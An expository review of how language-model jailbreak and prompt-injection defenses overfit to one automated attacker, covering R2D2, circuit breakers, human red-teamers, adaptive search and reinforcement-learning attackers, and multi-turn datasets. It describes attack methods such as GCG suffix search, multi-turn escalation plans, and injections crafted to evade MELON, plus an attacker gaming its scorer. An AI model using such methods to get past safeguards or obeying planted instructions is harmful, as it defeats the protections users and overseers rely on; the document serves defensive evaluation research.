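# Defenses overfitted to one automated attacker, and testing them on held-out attack strategies

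## Why a defense can look robust after one attacker is blocked

Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, says that the attacker turns a harmful prompt the model would refuse into a different prompt, and that the jailbreak succeeds if the model's response serves the intent of the original. A single-turn attack does this in one message, while a multi-turn attack uses several and usually approaches the harmful request gradually.

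Most attacks follow a recognisable strategy, a general way of presenting the request such as role play, a hypothetical framing or gradual escalation. An attacker can phrase the same role play in thousands of ways without changing the strategy that makes it work.

Language models that act as agents, reading email or web pages and calling software tools, face a related attack called indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this attack from a jailbreak by who controls the input. Refusing is enough in a jailbreak because the user is the attacker, but the user of an agent under injection is innocent, so the agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task.

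People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how automated search has since taken over much of the work. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test cases for another. In 2023, GCG used the target model's gradients to search for effective suffixes, and PAIR had an attacker model revise its prompts in a loop with the target. An automated attacker is a program, usually a language model, that writes and revises attacks without a person. Many recent ones are trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an attack, a second program (the judge) decides whether the target complied, and each success makes the attacker more likely to write similar attacks. Attacks fixed in advance are called static, while those the attacker revises in response to the defense are called adaptive.

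Developers can also use the same program to build a defense. In adversarial training, they run the attacker against the model, keep the attacks that succeed, and train the model to resist them. Writing attacks by hand does not scale, as He and colleagues point out, and companies and academic groups commonly use an automated attacker instead.

Researchers usually measure attacks and defenses by attack success rate (ASR), a term used for two different quantities. Xu and colleagues define it as the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published figures instead give the share of harmful goals for which the attacker succeeds, often with many tries at each goal. The second can be much higher. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1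 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, the number of tries in one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize, that chance is 98%. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a high-randomness setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success.

An ASR therefore means little without the number of attempts. It also falls when a model starts refusing harmless requests (over-refusal), which makes a defense look better than it is. Yet 20 of the 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed assessed jailbreaks by ASR alone.

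### The argument, with three strategies

Suppose a developer trains an attacker and rewards it only for success. Once the attacker finds a strategy that works, it gets as much reward for repeating that strategy as for finding another, and repeating it is less likely to fail. Its output becomes mostly one strategy in many wordings. The developer trains the target model on this output, and the model learns to resist that strategy. The developer then runs the same attacker again, sees that its attack success rate has collapsed, and reports a large gain in robustness. But nobody has tested the model against the strategies that the attacker dropped early or never found.

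Suppose an attacker uses strategy A in 90% of its attempts, B in 8% and C in 2%, and each strategy succeeds half the time. Its ASR per attempt is 50%. If the developer blocks A completely but leaves B and C unchanged, only the 10% of attempts that use B or C can succeed, so the ASR falls to 0.10 × 0.5, or 5%. A second attacker that uses only B still has an ASR of 50%.

| Attacker | What the ASR counts | Before | After blocking A |
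|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix of A, B and C | Attempts | 50% | 5% |
| Original mix of A, B and C | Goals, ten tries each | 99.9% | 40% |
| B only | Attempts | 50% | 50% |
| B only | Goals, ten tries each | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| A, B and C in equal shares | Attempts | 50% | 33% |

By the formula above, even the original attacker still reaches its goal in about 40% of cases if it can try ten times (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). This assumes that the tries are independent. Tries at one goal with one model tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is probably lower, though still well above 5% unless the tries almost always have the same outcome.

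The example assumes that B still works after A is blocked, which may not be true. A model trained against role play might learn to recognise the harmful request underneath, and would then resist a hypothetical framing as well. Whether it does has to be tested, but a retest with the original attacker can barely detect the difference. The retest would show 0% if the training had blocked all three strategies, and it shows 5% with two of the three unblocked. If the attacker had narrowed to A alone, the retest would show 0% in both cases.

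Attackers have also narrowed in real training runs. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other in three runs, with success as the attacker's only reward. By the end, the spread among attacks written for the same goal had shrunk to between 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's, while attack success kept rising. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) reviewed the records of these runs and found that hypothetical framing had grown from 7–8% of attacks in the first updates to 74%, 62% and 41% in the last. Both papers are by one author and use one pair of models, and an automated labeller assigned the strategies. The 90% in the example is more extreme than any of the three runs, but still plausible.

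He and colleagues' central finding is that an attacker can succeed often and still be poor for training a defense. They compared two reinforcement-learning attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B, using attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs on which the agent carried out the injected task. During its own training, PISmith reached an ASR of 68.75%, while RL-Hammer reached only 33.39%. But the agent adversarially trained against PISmith was less robust to new attacks. Under the strongest of three attacks that neither defense had seen, the ASR was 47.5% for that agent and 27.5% for the one trained against RL-Hammer. Both attackers include or have been studied with incentives for variety, but these reward differences in the text, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing or adding unrelated sentences. He and colleagues attribute the gap only partly to narrowness in the attacks,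 and this caution is warranted because the two attackers also differ in other ways and the comparison covers only one model.

### Three ways to hold attacks out

The remedy is to test the defense on attacks from outside its training, and a tester can define "outside" in several ways.

One way to hold out attacks is by strategy family, a group of strategies that work similarly. The developer trains the defense on some families and tests it on the rest. In the example, that means training on A and testing on B and C. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) follows this pattern. Its attackers draw on a library of attack skills, and its tests separate methods whose skills the defense has seen from a method whose skills it has not. How the tester groups strategies into families matters a lot, because if B closely resembles A, blocking B is weak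 evidence that the defense can block unfamiliar strategies.

Holding out by date means training on attacks known by a certain date and testing on those that appeared later. This comes closest to what a deployed system faces. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads.

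A cross-attack test can also show whether a defense is overfitted, by training it on one attacker's output and testing it against another's. *CHASE* (2026) kept the base model, training procedure and evaluation fixed and changed only the source of the training attacks, from its own attacker to stored PAIR attacks. The defense trained on PAIR sharply reduced PAIR's success but did poorly against attacks that work differently. Its mean reduction in attack success was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the defense trained on *CHASE*'s own attacker. The researchers had an interest in their own attacker giving the better result, but the PAIR-trained defense's sharp drop in effectiveness from PAIR to other attacks does not depend on that comparison.

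Different automated attackers may use the same strategy. If two attackers both rely on role play, for example, testing a defense fitted to one against the other is still effectively an in-distribution test. A test can also change both the attacker and the strategy, as in the co-evolution study, where the unseen-skill method, Jailbreak-R1, is also a separate attacker.

Experimenters often hold out something other than attack strategies but describe the result in similar words. Tava split a list of harmful requests into training, development and test portions, which is a sensible precaution against a model that memorises topics. But an attacker can use the same strategy on a new topic. In the three-strategy example, the original attacker would also score about 5% on new topics, and the test would still miss B. Other experiments test attacks on a different target model. Xu and colleagues measure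 this as transferability, the success rate of prompts made for one model when someone sends them to another. It measures the reach of an attack more than the breadth of any defense.

A held-out test does not replace an adaptive one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, says that held-out attacks test whether a defense generalises over a declared range of attacks, while a renewed adaptive attack tests whether the defense has changed where the model is vulnerable. An adaptive attacker that finds A blocked might discover B by itself if it keeps exploring. A held-out test with B does not depend on that exploration, but its result can mislead for other reasons, for instance if the held-out attack is weak.

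### The precedent in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone trained a language model against jailbreaks. An adversarial example for a classifier is a picture with small pixel changes chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. Ideally, adversarial training would minimise the classifier's error on the worst change within some size limit. Finding that change takes a lot of computation, so for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, developers used a single-step attack, which computes once how the classifier's loss responds to each pixel and then shifts every pixel by the permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. Training then reduces the loss on the pictures this one attack produces. That loss can become small either because no change within the limit fools the classifier any more, or because the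 attack no longer finds the changes that do.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the second possibility had occurred with Inception v3, a well-known classifier. Earlier researchers had trained it on a single-step attack and concluded that its robustness should extend to attackers without access to its parameters. The table gives the share of test images that three versions of the classifier got wrong. Tramèr and colleagues computed the "transferred" attacks on other models that were not used in training.

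| Test | No defense | Trained on its own single-step attack | Ensemble training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 22.0% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| The single-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% | 43.3% |
| Worst transferred attack | 51.2% | 40.8% | 33.4% |

The defended classifier did almost as well against the single-step attack it was trained on as it did on unaltered images. It did much worse against transferred attacks, and its error rose to 64.8% when Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the single-step attack. Their remedy, ensemble training, also trains the classifier on attacks computed on several other fixed models. Anyone who tested only with the original single-step attack would have ranked the ensemble-trained classifier far behind the one it improves on.

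Inception v3 had distorted the gradient used to compute the attack, an effect known as gradient masking, so attacks computed on the defended classifier were weak even against undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues accordingly credit most of their gain to generating attacks on models that the training could not influence, and only a marginal part to the greater diversity of attacks. The parallel with language models is therefore limited, because a language model trained on a stored set of prompts cannot weaken those prompts as gradient masking weakened the attacks on Inception v3.

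Kang and colleagues built a reusable test from six attacks, including simulated fog, simulated snow and elastic warping, and asked developers to keep all six out of training. So that a weak attack would not make a defense look strong, they divided a classifier's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy they could get from training against that same attack, and multiplied by 100. They then trained classifiers against the most common attack of the time, which limits how much any single pixel may change, at increasing strengths. As the limit rose from 4 to 32, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average score on the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

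Even 31.8 is more than twice the 14.0 of a classifier with no adversarial training, so the training did carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Past a certain point, more adversarial training raised the score on the familiar attack but lowered the scores on the others. A test with the familiar attack alone would have shown steady progress over most of that range. Adding a second attack to the training hardly helped. The best average was 50.7 for training on another standard attack alone and 50.9 for training on the two together.

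Later papers differed on how widespread the problem was. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) reported it even in classifiers trained on more compute-intensive multi-step attacks, which others had considered the solution. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed changes to the training objective and claimed that they made even single-step training robust to multi-step attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defined an adversary as unforeseen when the set of attacks available to it strictly contains the set the defender trained for. Because the larger set includes every training attack, its worst-case loss is at least as high, so the defender's worst-case loss on the training attacks is only a lower bound on the loss that such an adversary can inflict.

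## Published defenses retested with other attacks and by people

Since 2024, several groups have attacked published language-model defenses with methods the designers had not used in their own tests. The attack success rate (ASR) usually rose sharply. A rise alone does not show that a defense was overfitted, because the new attacker may be stronger or get more tries, and would then also do better against an undefended model. It therefore helps to know each attacker's ASR on the undefended model and how much the defense lowers it.

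### R2D2, a model trained against one suffix attack

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a common test for attacks and defenses. They collected 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. They also trained their own model, R2D2, to resist GCG, the gradient-based suffix search. GCG changes the suffix piece by piece to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement, and the final suffix usually looks like nonsense to people.

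Producing one GCG attack from scratch took 20 minutes on a single high-end processor, too slow to repeat throughout training. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them a little at a time. At each of 500 training steps they drew eight attacks from the pool, ran five steps of GCG on each against the model as it then stood, and updated the model on the results. Write f(t | x) for the probability that the model gives to text t after prompt x. For an attack x with its phrase of agreement t, they used two losses:

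L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x))

L_toward = −log f(refusal | x)

L_away is small when the model is unlikely to produce the phrase of agreement, and L_toward is small when it is likely to produce a fixed refusal. A further loss on ordinary conversations kept the model useful. Every 50 steps, the training procedure restarted a fifth of the pool to make the attacks more varied, but every new attack was still a GCG suffix.

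The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base model but not trained to refuse. The ASR is the share of finished prompts that worked, excluding drafts the attacker discarded.

| Attack | Source of the prompt | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The plain harmful request | about 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human templates | Fixed jailbreaks that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
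| Zero-Shot | A language model, without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | A language model, shown earlier prompts that scored well | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | A language model that revises after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | A language model that revises along several branches | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP-Transfer | Prompts that TAP wrote against GPT-4 | 69.3% | 54.3% |

R2D2's training cut GCG's ASR by 92%, but PAIR's by only 18% and TAP's by 9%. The most likely explanation is that R2D2 had learned to resist suffixes, while PAIR and TAP reword the request in fluent language. General strength does not explain the difference, because GCG was, if anything, slightly stronger than PAIR and TAP on Zephyr. Adapting to R2D2 was also unnecessary, since TAP-Transfer prompts written for a different model and sent unchanged worked 54.3% of the time.

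R2D2 complied with 14.2% of plain requests but only 5.5% of those with a GCG suffix, probably because its training had paired such suffixes with refusals. A developer who tested R2D2 with GCG alone would have reported a lower attack success rate than one who used plain requests.

R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr did, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that adversarial training can make a model broadly robust. Part of the gain, though, comes from R2D2 refusing plain requests that Zephyr answers. The human templates did no better than the plain request on either model, so this difference mostly explains why their success rate fell from 66.0% on Zephyr to 13.6% on R2D2.

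Zephyr is also not exactly R2D2 without the defense, since Zephyr's developers had tuned it further on preference data. But the gap between attacks is too large for that to matter much, and it widens without the copyright requests, which few models fulfil under any attack. On the 200 standard behaviors, R2D2's ASR was 0% under GCG and 76.5% under TAP. Mazeika and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested that developers may need to train on several dissimilar attacks.

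### Defenses without a training attack, tested by people

Three of R2D2's designers then helped develop a defense that does not depend on choosing the right attacks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retested R2D2 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* and found attack success rates of 7.8% under GCG, 59.9% under PAIR and 68.7% under TAP-Transfer. Their alternative, representation rerouting (RR), works on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes and generates text.

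RR uses a set of harmful text and a set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. The developer trains a modified copy of the model and compares its activations with the original's. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values set to zero, so training pushes the copy's activations towards a right angle with the original's. On ordinary text, the loss is the distance between them, so the copy keeps behaving like the original. If this works, a model that has started a harmful answer will produce gibberish or a refusal instead of continuing, whatever the prompt.

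Zou and colleagues therefore call the method attack-agnostic, although they used static attacks from HarmBench to help choose its settings. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, RR lowered the ASR from 44.5% to 2.5% under GCG and from 18.7% to 7.5% under PAIR. For Cygnet, which combines RR with related methods, they reported an ASR of 0% under every attack but one. That attack, which directly alters the vectors that represent the model's input, reached 7.9% on Cygnet and 9.6% on the RR model.

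Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% attack success rate on circuit-breaker models after a few simple changes to this same type of attack. The designers had already tested the type, but this version was stronger. The attack requires access to the model's internals, and Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong, so the result has little bearing on attackers who can only type into a chat window.

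In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defenses against experienced red teamers (people who probe systems for weaknesses) working with the company Scale AI. Most of the red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They worked through a chat interface and could take as many turns as they liked, but they could not see the model's internals or write any part of its responses.

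The targets included RR, Cygnet, latent adversarial training (LAT) and DeRTa, all built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. LAT perturbs the model's activations during training, instead of its input text, and trains the model to behave safely despite the perturbation. DeRTa trains a model to break off and refuse at later points in a reply as well as at the start. Li and colleagues deliberately left out defenses trained against one particular attack, such as R2D2, so their study cannot show that training on one attacker caused a failure. It can still show how well a defense's results under the usual automated attacks predict its results against people.

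For each of 240 HarmBench behaviors, one red teamer had up to 30 minutes to attempt a jailbreak. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second red teamer started over, and if a reviewer rejected an apparent success, a third did. A jailbreak counted only if the red teamer who produced it, a reviewer, and finally GPT-4o all judged it successful. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the responses first, and one person checked those it flagged. The procedure was, if anything, stricter on the human attacks than on the automated ones.

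The attack success rate (ASR) in the next table is the share of behaviors for which an attack succeeded. The ensemble column counts a behavior if any of six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, succeeded.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Ensemble of six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

People also broke Cygnet on 70.4% of behaviors. The 0% success rate for automated attacks comes from a test by Cygnet's designers, who may have given the model different instructions. Li and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two figures directly.

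The human attackers had many turns, while the automated attacks had one. Up to three people could work on a behavior, and each could change approach after seeing a reply. The extra turns probably mattered a good deal, since about 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to a single turn in later work, which would separate the effect of turns from that of human skill. They say their results are evidence of a vulnerability, not a one-to-one comparison of people with machines.

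The larger gap in the results is the lack of human attacks on the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct. If people could break that model on nearly every behavior, RR's 51.7% would mean real protection. The difference between RR and DeRTa suggests that RR gives some protection, because both faced attackers from the same pool under the same rules.

The study offers some evidence that people's attacks differed from the automated ones in strategy as well as strength. The automated ensemble did about equally well against RR and LAT, but people succeeded on 24 percentage points more of the behaviors against LAT than against RR. A stronger attacker using the same strategies could have produced this difference, but it is easier to explain if people used strategies that the automated attacks lacked and LAT was more vulnerable to them. The red teamers' comments also describe weak points that differed between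 defenses. Several relied on a game of reversed meanings against Cygnet and DeRTa, but two found LAT almost immune to it. RR tended to lapse into gibberish at certain words, and the red teamers had more success against it when they replaced those words with invented terms.

These comments come from an optional survey, and different people attacked different defenses. The comments also count in part against the idea that people succeeded by using new strategies, because direct requests were among the tactics that worked on all four models. Those successes probably owe more to persistence or to what came earlier in the conversation. Some red teamers also complained that the defended models refused or garbled harmless requests, so the defenses failed against people even though some over-refusal should have made the models harder to attack.

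Li and colleagues found a similar gap for a defense based on unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. On 43 biosecurity questions, human attackers' success rate at recovering the knowledge was 25.6 percentage points higher than the automated ensemble's. The human attackers had no time limit per question and spent 240 hours in total, so the number of tries is an even more serious confound in this test.

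Li and colleagues sent their results to the designers before publication, and their acknowledgements thank at least one designer of each of RR, Cygnet, LAT and DeRTa for assistance or feedback. This is the closest thing to a reply from the designers, and it shows cooperation with the test but not necessarily agreement with its conclusions.

### Attackers that adapt to each defense

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Attacker Moves Second* by choosing, for each of 12 defenses, the attack they thought most likely to work. Most of the defenses had a reported ASR near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

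All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the promising ones, and updates its method of proposing before it starts again. GCG fits this description, and so does a person at a keyboard. The two attacks that did most of the automated work were these:

- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model has five tries per session and sees the system's reply and a score after each. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions per goal, trained the attacker on the scores, and gave it the methods section of the paper that describes the defense.
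- In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and a database keeps the best attempts of various kinds as material for the next round. The attacker can query the system up to 800 times per goal.

Defenses that only add text to the prompt did badly. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts of the input, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defenses, but the search attack's success rate was above 95% against both. RPO, which optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks, failed against the reinforcement-learning attack on 98% of goals.

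Defenses that change the model by training did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against circuit breakers on HarmBench and against StruQ, a defense against prompt injection. Meta SecAlign, another defense against injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues describe all three defenses as training on adversarial examples, which fits circuit breakers poorly, since that method trains on harmful text. They draw a parallel with image classifiers, where only training against attacks optimised during the training itself gave meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used. R2D2 fits this pattern, since it was trained against attacks optimised during training and gained meaningful robustness only to that kind of attack.

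A filter is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. The search attack got past three of the four filters on more than 90% of goals and past the fourth, PIGuard, on 71%.

The last group of defenses relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably come from a planted instruction. The search attack beat MELON on 76% of goals without being told how the defense worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a full description of MELON, the attacker soon found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the ASR rose to 95%. The attack method and the defense stayed the same, so the increase came from the better strategy the attacker found once it knew how MELON worked.

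### How much of the adaptive result is strength

Nasr and colleagues deliberately made their attackers strong because they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken at all. They say they did not set out to measure how hard it is to break one. For the search attack, however, they also report results on undefended models. These results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against an agent that carries out office and travel tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated over scenarios, 80 in most rows. "Static" is one fixed attack template from the benchmark, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes.

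| Defense | Static, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
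| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

The search attack is much stronger than the static one, with or without a defense. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack scored 0% even with no defense, so a designer who tested with it could have reported perfect robustness for any defense, even an ineffective one.

With up to 800 queries per scenario, the ASR can stay high even if a defense makes each query much less likely to succeed, so the number of queries before the first success is more informative. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 with no defense and only 14 with spotlighting or prompt sandwiching. PIGuard raised the median to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%, so much of its apparent robustness may be over-refusal.

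Meta SecAlign is the most relevant case here because it is an adversarially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, which Nasr and colleagues also tested. The training cut the ASR of the static template from 35% to 5%, but it cut the ASR of the search attack only from 100% to 96%. It did make the search harder, raising the median number of queries from 14 to 37, or about 2.6 times as many. A test with only the static template would suggest that the training had removed most of the danger. This fits what one would expect from a defense fitted to familiar attacks, though the ceiling at 100% makes it hard to say how much of the protection carried over to the search attack.

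The results on GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided than the paper's summary of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on prompting add no robustness, yet spotlighting lowered the search attack's ASR on this model from 75% to 47% without reducing the share of tasks completed. They predict that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, and they may well be right. They also report high variance between search runs, which may be why one filter appears to have made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack.

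The 100% ASR against circuit breakers on HarmBench is reported without a baseline figure for the same attacker on the undefended model. Published ASRs for this defense range from 7.5% for PAIR in the designers' test, through 51.7% for Scale AI's red teamers, to 100% for an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. These attackers differ in skill, budget and access as well as strategy, so the increase cannot be attributed to new strategies alone.

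Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among those their search attack had used, which included encodings, other languages and imitation system messages. A known strategy can still work against a defense that was not designed for it. Prompt sandwiching, for instance, reminds the agent of the user's task, but this does not help when an attack presents the planted instruction as a step the task requires, as one successful attack did. Their finding suggests that a designer could have found many of these weaknesses by trying known strategies with more effort.

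### The human contest and the limits of automated tests

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios, watched the agent respond and tried again, without knowing whether a defense was in place. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

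The 100% success rate is for all participants combined, as many as several hundred people on one scenario, while the search attack ran only once on each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. So the contest is better evidence that having many independent attackers helps than that a typical person outperforms the search attack.

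The results against MELON show how counting attempts differs from counting goals. At most 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any one model, but participants produced 69 successful injections.

Sander Schulhoff, one of the contest's organisers, wrote the 2024 description of prompt sandwiching that the paper cites as its source for that defense. He is also one of the paper's main contributors, so he helped to break a defense he had promoted.

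Nasr and colleagues consider automated attacks useful but unreliable. Their own automated attackers broke most of the defenses, which shows that automation can expose serious weaknesses at scale. But the attackers sometimes missed what people found, and sometimes learned to exploit the scoring program instead of breaking the defense. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing meaningful about the defense. The researchers therefore checked all the attacks by hand. They believe that a defense must resist strong automated attacks to count as robust, but that this is never sufficient, and that designers should not treat any such attack as a target to train against.

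## Multi-turn safety data tested against a second multi-turn attacker

Automated attackers, like Scale AI's red teamers, can spread a jailbreak over several turns, and developers have turned those conversations into training data. A tester can compare datasets from two different attackers by training the same model on each and running both attackers against both versions. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Teaming* with their own dataset and one from an earlier attacker, ActorAttack.

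### How the two attackers plan a conversation

*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ActorAttack, since renamed ActorBreaker, which approaches a harmful goal through people and things connected with it. For each goal, a language model fills in a small tree with two levels. The first level holds six kinds of connection, such as whoever originated the harmful idea, spread it or tried to regulate it. The second holds names of people, books or social movements, for example. The attacker picks a name, plans a chain of topics from it to the goal, and writes up to five questions along that chain. It can write them all before contacting the target because it predicts the target's replies. Ren and colleagues expected these predictions to work because language models learn from similar data and may give similar answers. In an optional step, the attacker adapts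 its questions to the real replies, for example by softening a word that the target objected to.

Ren and colleagues then used ActorAttack to build a multi-turn safety dataset, which Rahman and colleagues call SafeMTData. Models trained on it resisted the attack better but lost some usefulness.

X-Teaming, released in April 2025, divides the work among a planner, an attacker, a verifier and an optimizer, all language models. The planner writes 50 plans for each goal in batches of ten, and it sees the previous batch so that it can avoid repetition. Each plan has a persona, a context, an approach, and an outline of turns that lead from a neutral topic to the goal. In the standard setting, the attacker tries ten of these plans, with up to seven turns each. The verifier grades every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 5 counts as success. If the grade holds steady or rises, the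 attacker moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, the optimizer rewrites the last message using the verifier's explanation, up to four times. If the attacker finishes the outline with turns remaining, the planner extends it to suit the conversation so far.

To make the XGuard-Train dataset, Rahman and colleagues took 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories and had the planner write two to five plans for each. They ran the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and when an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal. The dataset has 30,695 conversations, roughly 20 times as many as SafeMTData, with about five turns each.

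Rahman and colleagues also claim that X-Teaming's attacks are more varied than ActorAttack's, with diversity scores of 0.702 against 0.278 for plans and 0.466 against 0.288 for messages. The comparison of messages is fairer, because X-Teaming's plans contain personas and contexts while ActorAttack's contain names and relationships. Both scores measure how much texts differ in meaning, but two messages can differ a lot and still follow the same strategy.

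### The cross-attack test

Rahman and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: one on general instruction data alone, one with SafeMTData added, and one with 14,000 XGuard-Train conversations added. They did the same with Qwen-2.5-7B. The ASR in the table is the share of HarmBench behaviors for which the attacker succeeded at least once.

| Model | Training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
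|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General data only | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | General data only | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | With SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | With XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

On both models, each dataset gave the better protection against the attacker that produced it. On Llama, SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's ASR by 80% but X-Teaming's by only 39%, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to over-optimisation for ActorAttack. Their own dataset, XGuard-Train, has a milder form of the same weakness, since it cut X-Teaming's ASR by 72% and ActorAttack's by 57%. The contrast is sharper on Qwen, where SafeMTData hardly affected X-Teaming and XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's ASR by only 15%, or about five behaviors out of 159.

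The X-Teaming figures for the two safety-trained Llama models come from the paper's text. Its results table gives much higher figures of 93.7% after SafeMTData and 52.2% after XGuard-Train, but marks both as results of a larger attack, with 50 plans, five rewriting tries and up to ten turns. The baseline's 80.5% isn't marked this way, so comparing it with 93.7% would wrongly suggest that SafeMTData made Llama more vulnerable. The lower figures probably come from the standard setting. The paper also uses them for its headline claim of a 28.3% improvement, which is the relative fall in average ASR over the two attackers, from 29.0% with SafeMTData to 20.8% with XGuard-Train. In both sets of figures, XGuard-Train protects better against X-Teaming than SafeMTData does.

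SafeMTData is also the smaller dataset, with only about 1,500 conversations. More data might well produce a better defense, but that would not explain why models trained on SafeMTData resisted ActorAttack better. Rahman and colleagues also chose X-Teaming's numbers of plans, turns and rewrites by testing them on a Llama 3 model trained on SafeMTData. They therefore tuned their attack partly to beat SafeMTData, which could have raised the attack's ASR against models trained on it.

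They also report results for that Llama 3 model under a third attacker, Crescendo, which opens with a harmless question and escalates in response to each reply. After training on SafeMTData, Crescendo's ASR fell from 60.0% to 12.0% and ActorAttack's fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, while X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. The Crescendo and ActorAttack figures for the original model match those that Ren and colleagues published, so the figures from before and after training may come from different teams' runs. Even so, SafeMTData seems to have protected the model about as well against Crescendo as against ActorAttack, perhaps because both escalate gradually. A tester who used Crescendo as the only second attacker would have concluded that SafeMTData generalises well.

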